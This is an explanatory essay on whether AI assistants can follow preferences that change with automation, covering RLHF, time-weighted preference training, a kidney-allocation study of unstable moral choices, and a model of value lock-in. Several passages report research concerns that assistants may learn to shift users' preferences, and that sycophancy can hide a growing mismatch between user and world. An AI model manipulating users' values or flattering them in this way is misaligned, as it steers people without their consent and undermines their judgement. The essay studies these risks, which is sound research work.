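# Whether advanced AI can follow human preferences as automation changes them

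## What preferences are, how they change and how AI systems learn them

AI assistants are programs that use large language models to answer questions and carry out tasks. Developers train them to act as people would want, and learn what people want almost entirely from records, such as text written years ago, paid workers' judgements of sample answers, and a user's earlier chats. But people's preferences change with age and experience, and may also change with economic conditions and with use of the assistants themselves.

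Automation, the use of machines for tasks that people used to do, could speed this up. Economists often measure its effect on workers by the labour share, the part of total income paid to people for their work. If an economy earns 100 and workers receive 60, the labour share is 60 per cent. If automation then triples income to 300 while workers' pay rises to 90, workers earn 50 per cent more, but their share falls to 30 per cent. The eventual share depends partly on what people choose to buy once machines make most things cheaply, and especially on whether they keep paying for one another's work.

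The two remaining questions are whether AI systems can follow changing preferences and what economists assume about preferences when they model a world in which machines do most of the work. They are related because AI assistants and economic forecasts both rely on people's past choices to estimate what they want.

One camp in AI holds that a system can keep its model of what people want close to what they want now ("tracking") by continuing to learn. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) warns that assistants tied to their users' past values may slow the change of those values, or in the worst case nearly stop it ("value lock-in"). *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) warns instead that an assistant trained as if preferences were fixed may learn to shift them. In economics, one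 family of models keeps preferences fixed and lets spending change with incomes and prices. Another treats preferences as endogenous, meaning that the economy and its institutions produce them. Critics object that forecasts of an automated economy assume both that human preferences will stay the same and that they will still guide what gets produced.

### Preferences, values and the numbers that stand for them

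A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) explains that a preference is subjective because it belongs to a person or group and doesn't imply that either option is objectively better. A preference is also comparative, unlike a desire for a single thing.

Suppose a woman who is learning Italian pays for an AI tutoring service. The service becomes free, and a month later she is paying a human tutor for two lessons a month. Someone who saw only her bank statements might conclude, perhaps wrongly, that her preferences had changed.

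Even the object of her preference is unclear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that people mostly care about what they can get out of a good, so whether someone prefers a load of wood to a crate of bricks depends on what they plan to do with the material. She may want fluent Italian, an hour of company, or someone who will notice if she skips her homework. Each would lead to a different guess about what she will buy when the AI tutor improves.

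A value is broader than a preference and lasts longer. It is a standard by which a person judges options and can also judge her own preferences, such as the belief that people ought to learn from people. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people construct their preferences from values and reasons, so a list of a person's choices leaves out much of what would explain them. Values also let people reject a preference they have. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "meta-preference" for a preference about one's own preferences, such as wanting to be rid of a prejudice one has noticed in oneself.

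Economists represent a person's preferences with a utility function U, which gives every option a number such that U(A) is larger than U(B) exactly when she prefers A to B. The numbers once stood for amounts of pleasure. Vilfredo Pareto objected in the early twentieth century that nobody had an accurate way to measure pleasure, and economists came to treat the ranking as basic and the numbers as a way of writing it down. A ranking can be written this way only if it has no cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, and is complete, meaning that she can compare any two options. Completeness is a demanding assumption, because people often haven't compared options that are new to them. Before AI tutoring existed, she had no view on whether she would prefer it to a human tutor, and automation will keep giving people options they have never had to rank.

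A reward function does a similar job for a machine. It gives a number R(s, a, s′) to each step in which the system starts in situation s, takes action a and ends up in situation s′. Training pushes the system towards the behaviour with the highest expected total over all steps. Carroll and colleagues observe that current methods of alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as people want) generally assume one reward function that never changes. They instead write the function as R_θ, where θ is the person's state of mind at the time, so the same person can score the same step differently on another day.

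The learner's stated preferences are what she reports when asked, and her revealed preferences are what her choices imply. Her reports may be dishonest or swayed by the wording of the question. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference through choice, without any reference to mental states, though economists have largely not gone that far. According to Franklin and colleagues, companies that run recommender systems widely abandoned users' ratings in favour of past behaviour, which better predicted what users would do. But choices can mislead too, since a person may have had no better option or may have traded one value off against another.

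Informed preferences, which philosophers also call ideal preferences, are the ones a person would have with full information, time to reflect and no pressure from others. They seem like the right target for an assistant, but nobody can observe them. Franklin and colleagues also point out that some people feel their truest preferences come out in the heat of the moment, so deciding which conditions count as ideal already requires knowing a person's meta-preferences.

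### Four explanations for one purchase

Perhaps the learner noticed during the free month that the AI tutor let her pronunciation mistakes pass. In that case, she had wanted good pronunciation all along, and only her belief about how to get it changed. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* distinguishes changes that come from a person's beliefs from changes in her basic evaluations. A rough test is whether she goes back to the tutor when she hears that an update has fixed the fault.

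Money could also explain it. Suppose the AI service used to cost £50 a month, the same as two human lessons. She may always have preferred having both to having the AI tutor alone, but couldn't afford both. Now she can have both for what she spent before. In that case her preferences haven't changed, and if the old prices returned, she would go back to her old choice. In 1977 the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued that changes in prices and income could explain even addiction, habit and fashion without any change in preferences. Their argument is one reason economists tend to take preferences as given.

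Or perhaps it was noise. People faced with the same choice twice do not always choose the same way. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, cites a study of two decision experiments in which about half of the participants chose in patterns that do not fit standard models of rational preference. Researchers who infer preferences from behaviour therefore build some randomness in. In machine learning the most common way to do so, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report, is a formula called Boltzmann rationality:

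P(c) ∝ exp(β · U(c))

Here P(c) is the probability of choosing option c, the sign ∝ means "is proportional to", U(c) is the utility she expects from c, and β measures how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she almost always picks the best. With two options, only the difference in utility matters:

P(human) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · [U(human) − U(AI)]))

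If β is 1 and the AI lesson is worth one unit more to her than the human lesson, she will still choose the human lesson about 27 per cent of the time. A single booking is therefore weak evidence of what she prefers. Five human lessons in five independent choices would be much stronger evidence that her utilities had changed, since the odds against that are about 700 to one if they have not.

Even with more data, an erratic month could mean either that she has become nearly indifferent between the tutors or that she has become careless, because the formula multiplies β by the difference in utility. Franklin and colleagues cite a proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that nobody can learn both how rational a person is and what she prefers from her behaviour without adding normative assumptions.

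The remaining possibility is that she wants something she did not want before. Months of talking to software might have left her caring about being taught by a person for its own sake. In that case, neither a better AI tutor nor the old prices would send her back. The earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives decent grounds for thinking such changes happen, though there is some dispute about this. Appetites shift with hormones and age, most people remember wanting different things as children, and training oneself out of a craving would make little sense if wants could not change. New information can also cause a real change in what someone wants. A teacher's memoir might start her caring about human teaching, and she might go on caring after learning that the author made up half of it.

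If an assistant's software treats one impulsive booking as a real change in her preferences, she will get advertisements for tutors she does not want. If it dismisses a real change as noise, it will keep sending her to the free service. Economists find it hard to distinguish the effect of money from a real change in preferences, because both can produce the same spending this year but quite different spending once prices change again.

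### How an assistant learns what people want, and as of what date

Developers build an assistant in stages. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. This writing expresses people's preferences indirectly, through the judgements they make in reviews, advice columns and arguments about how to bring up children. Because the collection ends at a cut-off date, the model absorbs a blend of attitudes from the years before it, weighted towards the topics people wrote about most.

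A pretrained model does not yet work well as an assistant. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), the pretrained model Llama 3.1 405B Base completes a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. It gives the right name but then continues with calendar facts and bits of legislation. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through the later stages of training, answers in two sentences and stops.

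Much of the direct teaching about preferences happens in one of those later stages, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert breaks it into three steps:

1. Developers train the language model to follow users' questions and instructions.
2. They collect comparisons, in which an annotator sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. From many such picks they train a reward model, which gives any answer a score.
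3. They adjust the language model so that its answers score higher.

The usual model linking scores to picks is the Bradley–Terry model, which is the tutoring formula with β set to 1. If two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, the probability that the annotator picks the first is 1 / (1 + exp(−[r₁ − r₂])). Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded picks as probable as possible. Adding ten to every score would change none of these probabilities, so a score means nothing by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the reward model as a proxy and cautions that the comparisons do not determine how it should score answers unlike those in the data. The labels may come from ordinary annotators, experts, another AI system or automatic checks, but probably not from the woman learning Italian.

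RLHF teaches a model the values people expressed when they compared its outputs. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes an offline version, which uses existing comparisons, from an online version, in which developers gather more during training. Even the online version reflects people's values only up to the last round of collection, because the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) normally stay fixed after release until the next update. On one reading that Carroll and colleagues offer, developers learn the reward function at a starting time and use it to judge everything the system does afterwards, however much people change.

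Developers also write principles down. In constitutional AI, a model judges answers against a written list of principles, and its judgments replace some human labels. A model specification sets out how the developer wants the assistant to behave, and its relevant date is that of the version used in training. Rewriting a sentence is much quicker than collecting thousands of new comparisons, but the model still has to interpret a principle such as "be respectful", and its sense of what counts as respectful probably still comes largely from older text.

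Personalisation happens after release and separately for each user. An assistant with memory keeps notes or passages from past chats and draws on them when the same person returns, so it can adapt with no change to its weights. Tomašev and colleagues represent the process with one line of algebra:

M(t+1) = (1 − λ) · M(t) + λ · V(t)

V(t) stands for the user's values at time t, M(t) for the assistant's model of them, and λ, between 0 and 1, for the learning rate. Suppose λ is 0.1 and the learner's attachment to human teaching jumps once and then stays constant. The assistant's model covers about half the distance to the new value after seven updates and about 90 per cent after 22. The remaining distance is the lag. The model combines observations from different times, each counting for 10 per cent less than the one after it. With a long history, the weighted average age of the observations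 is nine updates.

Old information in a real memory file may not fade this smoothly. A remark she made in March may keep its full weight until somebody deletes it. The equation also makes the assistant's task easier by assuming it observes the user's actual values. A real assistant sees only what she types and picks, and any of the four explanations could still apply. A higher λ would shorten the lag, but it would also let one impulsive booking change the model more.

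## The view that AI can follow changing preferences by continuing to learn

On the most optimistic view, an assistant that serves last year's preferences just needs newer data. What people say and choose continually provides new evidence of what they want, so a system that keeps collecting this evidence should be able to keep up, with some lag.

There is good evidence that people's judgements of AI go out of date, and that researchers can measure how fast. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors put a question to two anonymous language models and then vote for the better answer, a tie, or "both are bad". They kept only votes on pairs of models whose versions never changed, about 1.26 million of them from May 2023 to August 2024. "Both are bad" votes averaged 17.1 per cent of the total, and their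 share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month for the same pair of models. The share also rose among votes from the same network address, so fussier new visitors can't be the whole explanation. When voters picked a winner, they chose the stronger model as often in August 2024 as in January.

This is mostly encouraging for the tracking view. Because the drift was common to nearly all the models, Chen and colleagues could estimate it from votes on some models and subtract it from votes on others, which cut the average trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. RLHF also relies largely on comparisons, which held steady. But they held steady partly because a comparison records only which answer is better, and what changed was how readily users found answers acceptable. A developer who collected only comparisons would miss that change. The votes also don't show whether people wanted more from the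 models or had become better at spotting mistakes.

### Retraining on newer judgements

The simplest remedy is to repeat the later stages of training with new comparisons. *Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of continual learning in language models, warns that re-running the whole process becomes impractical when regulations, cultural norms or newly discovered failures call for small corrections. Training on the newest data alone is cheaper, but the model may then lose things it learned earlier, such as refusing to help plan a robbery. The survey therefore describes the task as keeping two quantities low at once. Leaving out an optional term for stored examples, the loss is roughly:

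loss = misfit with current preferences + k · distance from earlier behaviour

A large k protects what the model already does well and slows its adaptation. *LifeAlign* (2025) similarly argues for "lifelong alignment", in which a model adapts to new preferences and social values while keeping what it learned in earlier training. But some earlier behaviour is worth keeping and some is out of date, and a penalty on distance alone discourages changes to both.

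A system can also learn after every interaction instead of waiting for the next round of training. *PREFER* (2026) describes software that summarises product reviews to suit each reader. When preferences stayed the same, a version that learned from feedback scored 0.40 on a measure of how well the evidence it chose suited the reader, while a version that did not learn scored 0.10. When a simulated reader gradually lost interest in one aspect of a product and took up another, the software adapted with a delay because it received feedback only after each summary. It recovered better when it chose some of its evidence at random, which kept it from settling too early on what the reader used to like.

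### Giving recent judgements more weight

Developers needn't discard old data altogether. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Ordinary DPO counts a comparison from three years ago as much as one from yesterday. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, instead multiply each comparison's contribution to the training loss by a weight:

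weight = γ^(T − t − 1)

Here T is the current time step, t is the step at which someone made the comparison, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.95 and T at 101, a comparison from step 100 has a weight of 1, one from step 90 has a weight of 0.60 and one from step 51 has a weight of 0.08. Suppose people compare an AI lesson with a human lesson once per step, and choose the AI lesson in steps 1 to 80 and the human lesson in steps 81 to 100. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to all 100 choices gives the human lesson a 20 per cent chance of being chosen next without weights and a 65 per cent chance with them.

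The drawback is that the estimate rests on less evidence. If preferences had never changed, those 100 weighted comparisons would be about as informative as 39 equally weighted ones. Son and colleagues accordingly divide the error into a learning part, which comes from having too little data, and a tracking part, which comes from using data about preferences that have since moved. Their mathematical guarantee uses this value:

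γ = 1 − √(B / (d · T))

B is an upper limit on the total change in preferences, and d is the number of parameters in the preference model. With eight parameters and 100 steps, γ is 0.95 if B is 2 and 0.90 if B is 8. The proof assumes that developers know B, which would be hard to estimate during rapid automation. Change also makes data less useful. The guaranteed limit on error shrinks with the fourth root of the number of comparisons, whereas methods for fixed preferences can achieve the square root. Halving the limit takes about sixteen times as much data, rather than four times as much.

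In experiments on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, Son and colleagues labelled the data with one reward model up to a certain step and a different one after it. When most labels flipped and the switch came late, weighted training beat ordinary DPO by as much as 20 percentage points at predicting the new labels. When nothing changed, the two methods did equally well. The researchers also gradually shifted opinions from those of survey respondents in the United States to those of respondents in Germany, Japan or Brazil. Weighted training reached above 60 per cent accuracy, against about 55 per cent for the ordinary methods. These demonstrations are useful, but they simulated changes in preferences and did not follow people who changed their minds.

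Weighting by age also discards old judgements that still hold. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) gives the example of a user who used to want short answers and now wants detailed ones, but cares about accuracy as much as ever. The paper's program chooses among answers from several language models and tracks its confidence about each kind of answer. In most such programs confidence only grows, but this one lowers its confidence about answers like the one it got wrong when a rating differs from the prediction by more than is usual for that user. Its confidence about other answers stays the same. In a test on ratings of 21 language models by 1,500 people, with some preferences artificially flipped, it scored 3 to 10 points higher than methods that discount or drop all old data alike. Methods that never updated did worse than choosing at random.

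### Staying uncertain and asking again

A system that is certain of someone's preferences has no reason to ask about them. Suppose an assistant is 95 per cent sure that the woman learning Italian prefers a human tutor. If it assumes that preferences never change, it will still be 95 per cent sure in a year. If it allows a 5 per cent chance each month that her preference flips, its confidence falls to 86 per cent after two months without new evidence and to 63 per cent after twelve. If a wrong booking is ten times as bad for her as having to answer a question, it is worth asking once the chance of error passes 10 per cent, in the second month. If her answers are reliable, it is worth asking again every third month after that.

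An assistant can also find out by trying something. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy's program chooses the answer with the highest value of:

predicted rating + c · e · u

The constant c sets how strongly the program favours uncertain answers, e is its recent average error for this user, and u is its uncertainty about this answer. Suppose c is 4, one answer has a predicted rating of 0.70 and an uncertainty of 0.05, and another has a predicted rating of 0.60 and an uncertainty of 0.20. When e is 0.05, the first answer scores higher, at 0.71 to 0.64. The user then gives a rating that differs from the prediction by 0.55. Because the newest error makes up 70 per cent of the average, e rises to 0.40, and the second, less certain answer now scores higher, at 0.92 to 0.78.

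This method is fast, but one careless rating has the same effect as a real change of preference. The rule that lowers the program's confidence applies in about 40 per cent of interactions, and people's preferences probably don't change that often. A false alarm does little harm when the result is one odd recommendation. Such experimenting would be much harder to defend if the system decided who gets medical treatment.

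### What people would want if they knew more

Even an honest and careful judgement may differ from the one the same person would make with more information. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) argues that judgements collected immediately can mislead when an AI's answer has delayed consequences, or when the facts needed to judge it emerge only after someone has acted on it. The learner might rate an easy, flattering lesson highly, then rate it lower after failing to order lunch in Rome.

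Developers could ask her after the lesson and again after the trip, and train a model to predict the later judgement from what is known at the time of the lesson. That would make informed preferences at least partly measurable. But she can report only on the consequences of the lessons she took, so the assistant would still have to guess how she would have felt about the others. The trip may also have changed what she wants, in which case her later judgement is not simply a better-informed version of the earlier one.

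### Keeping predictions apart from preferences

If preferences may change, another option is to keep them out of most of the training. In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) works out when it is better to train a system to make predictions without regard to anyone's preferences and apply the preferences afterwards.

In a hypothetical exam-preparation app, half the users have a 10 per cent chance of failing and half have a 30 per cent chance. A £20 lesson would guarantee a pass. If users mind failing as much as losing £400, all of them should take the lesson, so an app trained to give good advice under those preferences doesn't need to distinguish the two groups and could put everyone's chance of failing at 20 per cent. If users later come to mind failing only as much as losing £80, only the weaker half should take the lesson.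 An app that kept the two probabilities separate can change its advice at once, and the average cost is £14 per user. An app that has only the 20 per cent figure will advise nobody to take the lesson, at an average cost of £16.

Gans proves a general version of this. Under his condition, building preferences into training makes extra information less valuable to the training process, so the predictions bunch towards the average, as in the app. Users can't recover the information this blurs. Preference-free training keeps it, and users can ignore what they don't need, so this training does at least as well for any decision in which the user maximises expected utility.

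The proof also requires users to apply the best decision rule. In the example, users who put the cost of failing at £80 should take the lesson only if their chance of failing is above 25 per cent, and many people wouldn't work that out. When they don't, building preferences in can do better, because the system works out the threshold for them. Gans recommends applying preferences afterwards when aims may shift, and building them in when the main problem is that people struggle to turn predictions into decisions.

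This argument for separation is strong for tasks such as forecasting exam results, where the chance of failing is separate from how much someone minds failing. It is harder to apply to a conversational assistant, because whether an explanation is respectful or a poem is good depends on people's preferences. Without those preferences, there may be little left to train.

### Following values across nine centuries

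In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to test whether AI could follow the values of whole societies. They gathered 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022 and trained two Llama 3 models further on each century's writing. The resulting 18 models stood in for the people of nine centuries. The researchers converted each model's answers to a large set of moral dilemmas and worldview questions into 19 numbers, so they could measure how close an AI system's values were to those of a given century.

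In the first of three tests, the system received judgements from one century after another and had to stay close to those of the current century. The second tested prediction by giving extra credit for closeness to the judgements of later centuries. In the third, the stand-ins for people also learned from the AI system, so each could influence the other. Qiu and colleagues compared repeating RLHF or DPO every century with methods that projected past changes forward and trained on the forecast.

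Repeated DPO was best at following changing preferences, scoring 7.03 out of a possible 9, while repeated RLHF scored about 4. More surprisingly, repeated DPO also came first on the prediction test, slightly ahead of every method that made a forecast. Forecasting helped RLHF only when each century's training started from the original model instead of the previous century's version.

Qiu and colleagues call these results exploratory and far from conclusive, and acknowledge that the stand-in models had limited ability to reflect historical trends in values. Nearly all the text was in English. Each step lasted a century, so success would not show that a system could follow changes within one person's working life. The prediction test scores systems on how closely they match what people came to believe next, whether or not those beliefs were an improvement.

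The way Qiu and colleagues set up the problem has remained useful for longer than the scores. Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reuse it in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, a survey that lists change over time as one of three core challenges for alignment. In this description, people's values keep changing and the AI system has only partial evidence of what they currently are.

### Kidneys, and people who change their answers

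When researchers simulate a change in preferences, they know the change is real, but with people they have to work out whether it is. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants saw eight facts about each patient, such as years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and alcoholic drinks per day before diagnosis. They judged 60 pairs per session, in up to five sessions over as much as two weeks. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the order and layout shuffled so that people would be less likely to remember them. The results cover 404 people who completed at least three sessions.

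On average, people changed their answer to the same pair about 6 to 20 per cent of the time. They were steadiest when nearly all the facts favoured one patient. Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's choices in each session, and checked how often one session's model agreed with another's on 10,000 new pairs. They corrected for luck with this formula:

stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

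Two models score 0.6 if they agree on 80 per cent of pairs when chance would give 50 per cent. Stability fell slightly as the time between sessions grew (correlation −0.12).

People differed widely, which the averages do not show. Both the answers and the fitted models were relatively stable in one group of 147 people, but not in another group of 153. A neural network trained on each person's own choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher in the unstable group. For three of the four sessions that Keswani and colleagues used for training, the network's error rate in that group also rose as it was tested on sessions further from the training session. The increases were smaller for other participants.

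This supports the view that preference data become outdated, and suggests that this can happen within days. If people were merely careless at a constant rate, a model would predict their choices as well next week as tomorrow. But people's attention can change over time, as well as their moral views. The people with stable answers relied on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. They may have been tired, or they may have worked out what mattered to them. Developers should probably ignore the change if it came from fatigue and follow it if it came from reflection, but they can't tell which it was from the choices alone.

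That is a serious problem for the remedies above. Keswani and colleagues point out that giving recent choices more weight makes sense when people have really changed, while random answers call for methods that resist noise. Developers have to know which is happening before they can choose a method. The study has limits, since the patients were imaginary, the participants were not doctors, and two weeks is a short time for moral views to change. Over several years, real changes might be easier to tell apart from random answers.

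### Why a system can't be both fast and steady

In the equation that Tomašev and colleagues use for lag, a learning rate λ sets how far each new observation moves the assistant's model. Suppose each observation of the learner's attachment to human teaching has a random error, typically of one unit, while the attachment rises by 0.01 units per step. In the long run, noise leaves the model off by about √(λ / (2 − λ)) units, and the model trails the real value by 0.01 / λ units. A higher λ therefore reduces the lag but increases the error from noise.

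| Learning rate λ | Typical error from noise | Lag | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.02 | 0.58 |
| 0.1 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

The fast learner has almost no lag but copies her moods, while the slow learner averages out the moods along with much of the real change. The best learning rate in this example is about 0.07, which gives a combined error of 0.24. If her attachment rises ten times as fast, the best rate is about 0.3, and the error at that rate increases to 0.54. So if automation makes preferences change faster, even an assistant with the best learning rate will follow them less accurately unless it also gets better evidence.

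Asking again can give better evidence, because a slip will usually reverse itself and a real change should last. Repeating a question within a single session is especially useful, because few people change their moral views in an hour. If someone contradicts herself as often within a session as between sessions a week apart, the changes between sessions are probably noise too. But if the change was real, the assistant will be acting on an outdated preference while it waits for confirmation.

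*Pref-GUIDE* (2025), a method for training AI from live human ratings, avoids some of the difficulty by comparing only ratings given within the same five seconds, when the person's standards have probably not changed. It also treats differences smaller than 5 per cent of the scale as no preference. This gives cleaner comparisons, but a developer still has to decide what to do when later comparisons conflict with earlier ones.

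Response times may help identify changed preferences when choices alone can't, according to a theoretical argument in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026). The idea is that people choose quickly when they have a strong preference and slowly when the options are close. The kidney study partly fits this, since people who took longer gave slightly less stable answers. But participants whose answers and fitted models were both unstable responded faster than those whose answers varied while their models held steady. This may be because they thought less about each pair, so a quick answer could reflect either a strong preference or carelessness.

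Keswani and colleagues think that developers will have to ask people for their reasons. If the learner booked a human tutor because the AI service was down that day, the assistant should change nothing. If she says she wants a teacher who remembers her, the booking probably reflects a more lasting preference. Her reasons could still be mistaken, and developers couldn't tell from them whether the assistant had caused the change, since people can hold a preference that software has nudged them into as firmly as any other.

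## The view that AI trained on past values slows their change

The methods for reducing lag assume that people's values change independently of the assistant, but someone who talks to an assistant every day may grow closer to its picture of them. Suppose the woman learning Italian relies on an assistant to summarise the news, draft her messages and suggest what to do next, and its picture of her is a year old. Its suggestions suit the person she was last year, so her values may change more slowly than they otherwise would.

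If a whole society used such assistants, this could cause value lock-in. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind draw on two philosophers to explain why this would be bad. L. A. Paul argues that some experiences change people's values, and an assistant that keeps catering to someone's present values may steer her away from such experiences. Richard Pettigrew argues that a person should choose by weighing the values of her past, present and future selves. An assistant that learns only from records gives her future selves no weight.

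### A person, an assistant and a moving world

To the user's values V and the assistant's model of them, M, the Google DeepMind model adds E, the "environment", which stands for the values that would serve her best under current conditions. All three are points in a space with many dimensions, but one dimension is enough to show how the model works. Let it be the learner's attachment to being taught by people. If schools replace teachers with software, and her friends and employer stop caring how anyone learned Italian, E moves down the scale. Two equations describe what happens next:

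dV/dt = α · (M − V) + w · (E − V)

dM/dt = λ · (V − M)

In the first, the assistant pulls her values towards its model of her with strength α, and her own experience of the world pulls them towards E with weight w. In the second, the assistant learns about her at rate λ, as in the updating rule that gave its lag.

Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", though they acknowledge that this use of the term may not be standard. It measures how strongly the assistant influences the user. It doesn't measure how well the assistant does what she wants, since in their model the assistant carries out her requests faithfully whatever the value of α.

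Now let E move at a steady speed v. After a while V and M move at the same speed, each a constant distance behind. The assistant's model moves at speed v only if λ · (V − M) equals v, so it trails the user by v / λ. Across that gap it pulls her back with a force of α · v / λ. To keep moving at speed v, she needs a forward pull from E of v + α · v / λ. That pull is w times her distance from E, so:

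user's lag = (v / w) · (1 + α / λ)

assistant's lag = user's lag + v / λ

By default, the model has w at 0.05, λ at 0.1 and a drift of 0.002 per step. The formulas then give these lags:

| Pull α | Learning rate λ | User's lag | Assistant's lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.084 |

If the assistant exerts no pull on a person, she is 20 steps behind the world. With a pull of 0.5 she is 120 steps behind, or 40 if the assistant learns five times as fast. The added lag depends on the ratio of the assistant's pull (α) to its learning rate (λ), so a persuasive assistant does little harm if it keeps its picture of her up to date.

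At a learning rate of 0.1, the assistant is always 0.02 behind her, however hard it pulls, so she can't tell from that gap that she is falling further behind everything else. Tomašev and colleagues also prove that, under these assumptions, the combined error of user and assistant always grows with the strength of the pull, α, so any fixed pull above zero produces more error than no pull.

The algebra is correct, but these lags depend on E changing at a constant rate. In the simulations, E changes at random, and many of its steps cancel out. For random steps of the same size, the two equations give a typical lag of only about 0.006 with no pull and 0.015 with a pull of 0.5. So the effect would matter most during a long change in one direction, which many people expect from automation.

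### Sudden shocks and the trust trap

To study abrupt change, Tomašev and colleagues simulated 1,000 pairs of users and assistants, with values in 60 dimensions, and suddenly moved E by 0.8 units. They counted the steps until average utility recovered to 90 per cent of its earlier level. Recovery took longer when the assistants pulled harder, and much longer when they were both persuasive (α above 0.25) and slow to learn (λ below 0.1).

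After a larger shock of 1.5 units, users with a pull of 0.1 recovered quickly, while those with a pull of 0.5 were still far from E when the simulation ended 120 steps after the shock. The paper describes the second group as trapped, but its appendix proves that, for any positive settings, every gap that a shock opens will eventually close. For a single user, the two equations leave about 37 per cent of the gap after 120 steps with the strong pull, against 6 per cent with the weak one. After 500 steps, the strong pull leaves about 2 per cent.

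In this model, lock-in delays change for a long time but never stops it permanently. With a pull of 0.5, the gap takes about 89 steps to halve, compared with 14 steps with no pull. The model doesn't specify how long a step is, but if it were a month, halving the gap would take more than seven years instead of just over one.

People might be expected to abandon an assistant that was so out of date. The model's answer is the "trust trap", in which a user and her assistant agree with each other while both fall out of step with the world. The chance that she uses it depends only on how well it matches her:

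probability of use = exp(−γ · (V − M)²)

With γ at its default of 5, use in the equations falls to about 70 per cent after the large shock if the pull is weak, because users change and notice that the assistant hasn't. If the pull is strong, use never falls below about 94 per cent, and the users who are furthest behind have the least reason to leave.

Sycophancy, the tendency of assistants to agree with users whatever the facts, could hide a mismatch. Tomašev and colleagues represent it by multiplying γ by (1 − s), where s runs from 0 to just under 1. If the assistant's model is 0.5 units away from the user's values, she uses the assistant 29 per cent of the time with no sycophancy and 78 per cent of the time when s is 0.8.

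A real trap would need a loop in which using the assistant strengthens its influence and that influence sustains the use. The simulations include only the second half of this loop. A more general version of the equations in the paper makes the assistant's pull depend on use, but the simulations hold the strength of that pull, α, constant. In the simulations, someone who had almost given up her assistant would still be subject to its full pull. Her use affects only her utility, by determining how often the assistant acts for her.

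### Filtered news, developers' values and slow institutions

In the basic model, users learn about the world directly. An extension lets the assistant filter what they learn, so that a share φ of what a user takes to be the environment is really the assistant's model of her. If φ is one half, her lag at the default settings rises from 0.08 to 0.18, and it grows without limit as φ approaches 1. This is probably the paper's most realistic route to lock-in, since people already use assistants to search and summarise. It assumes that the assistant selects what fits the user's past values, but a developer could build one that did the opposite.

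Assistants also reflect values that their developers chose. Tomašev and colleagues add a fixed point C, standing for a developer's written principles, which attracts every assistant's model with weight c. The assistant's model then settles somewhere between the user's values and C, and the user is left with a lasting pull towards C of this strength:

α · c / (λ + c)

An assistant that learns only from its user stops pulling once the world stops changing and its model has caught up, but the pull towards C continues. Suppose two groups have best values of +1 and −1, with C halfway between them. If α, λ and c are all 0.1, the groups settle at +0.5 and −0.5. If α is 0.5, they settle at about +0.17 and −0.17. Ordinary social influence can have the same effect with no developer involved. At its default weight of 0.05, it brings the groups to +0.33 and −0.33. The harm here is that the groups lose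 their differences, and better tracking of each user would only partly prevent it.

People also make part of their own environment, because schools, employers and lawmakers respond to what most people want. In another extension, E moves at an outside speed v₀ but is also drawn towards the population's average values, with a strength κ that stands for how responsive institutions are. Society then changes at this speed:

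speed = v₀ / (1 + (κ / w) · (1 + α / λ))

If κ and w are both 0.05 and λ is 0.1, society changes at half the outside speed when assistants exert no pull, a third when their pull is 0.1, and a seventh when it is 0.5. Tomašev and colleagues call this "double stagnation", because assistants hold people back and people then hold back their institutions. Highly connected people could make this worse. When the researchers tied 10 per cent of a population to outdated assistants, tracking worsened by about 10 per cent across a random network, and by more in a network where a few people had most of the connections.

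The drop to half the outside speed happens even without AI, because responsive institutions adjust to people, and people in this model always lag behind their environment. By the paper's measure of utility, a user is better off in the stagnant society. With a pull of 0.5, she is 0.24 units behind an environment that changes regardless of her, but only about 0.03 behind one that adjusts to her. If double stagnation is bad, it is because society reaches some improvements late or never, which the model's utility doesn't count.

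### Loosening the pull when people need to change

The paper's proposed remedy is an assistant whose pull weakens when its user has fallen behind:

dα/dt = −η · α · (V − E)² + k · (α₀ − α)

The first term reduces the pull as the user's distance from E grows, and the second brings it back towards its normal level α₀. If α₀ is 0.5, η is 1 and k is 0.05, the pull falls towards 0.02 while the user is one unit away from E and returns to 0.5 once she has caught up.

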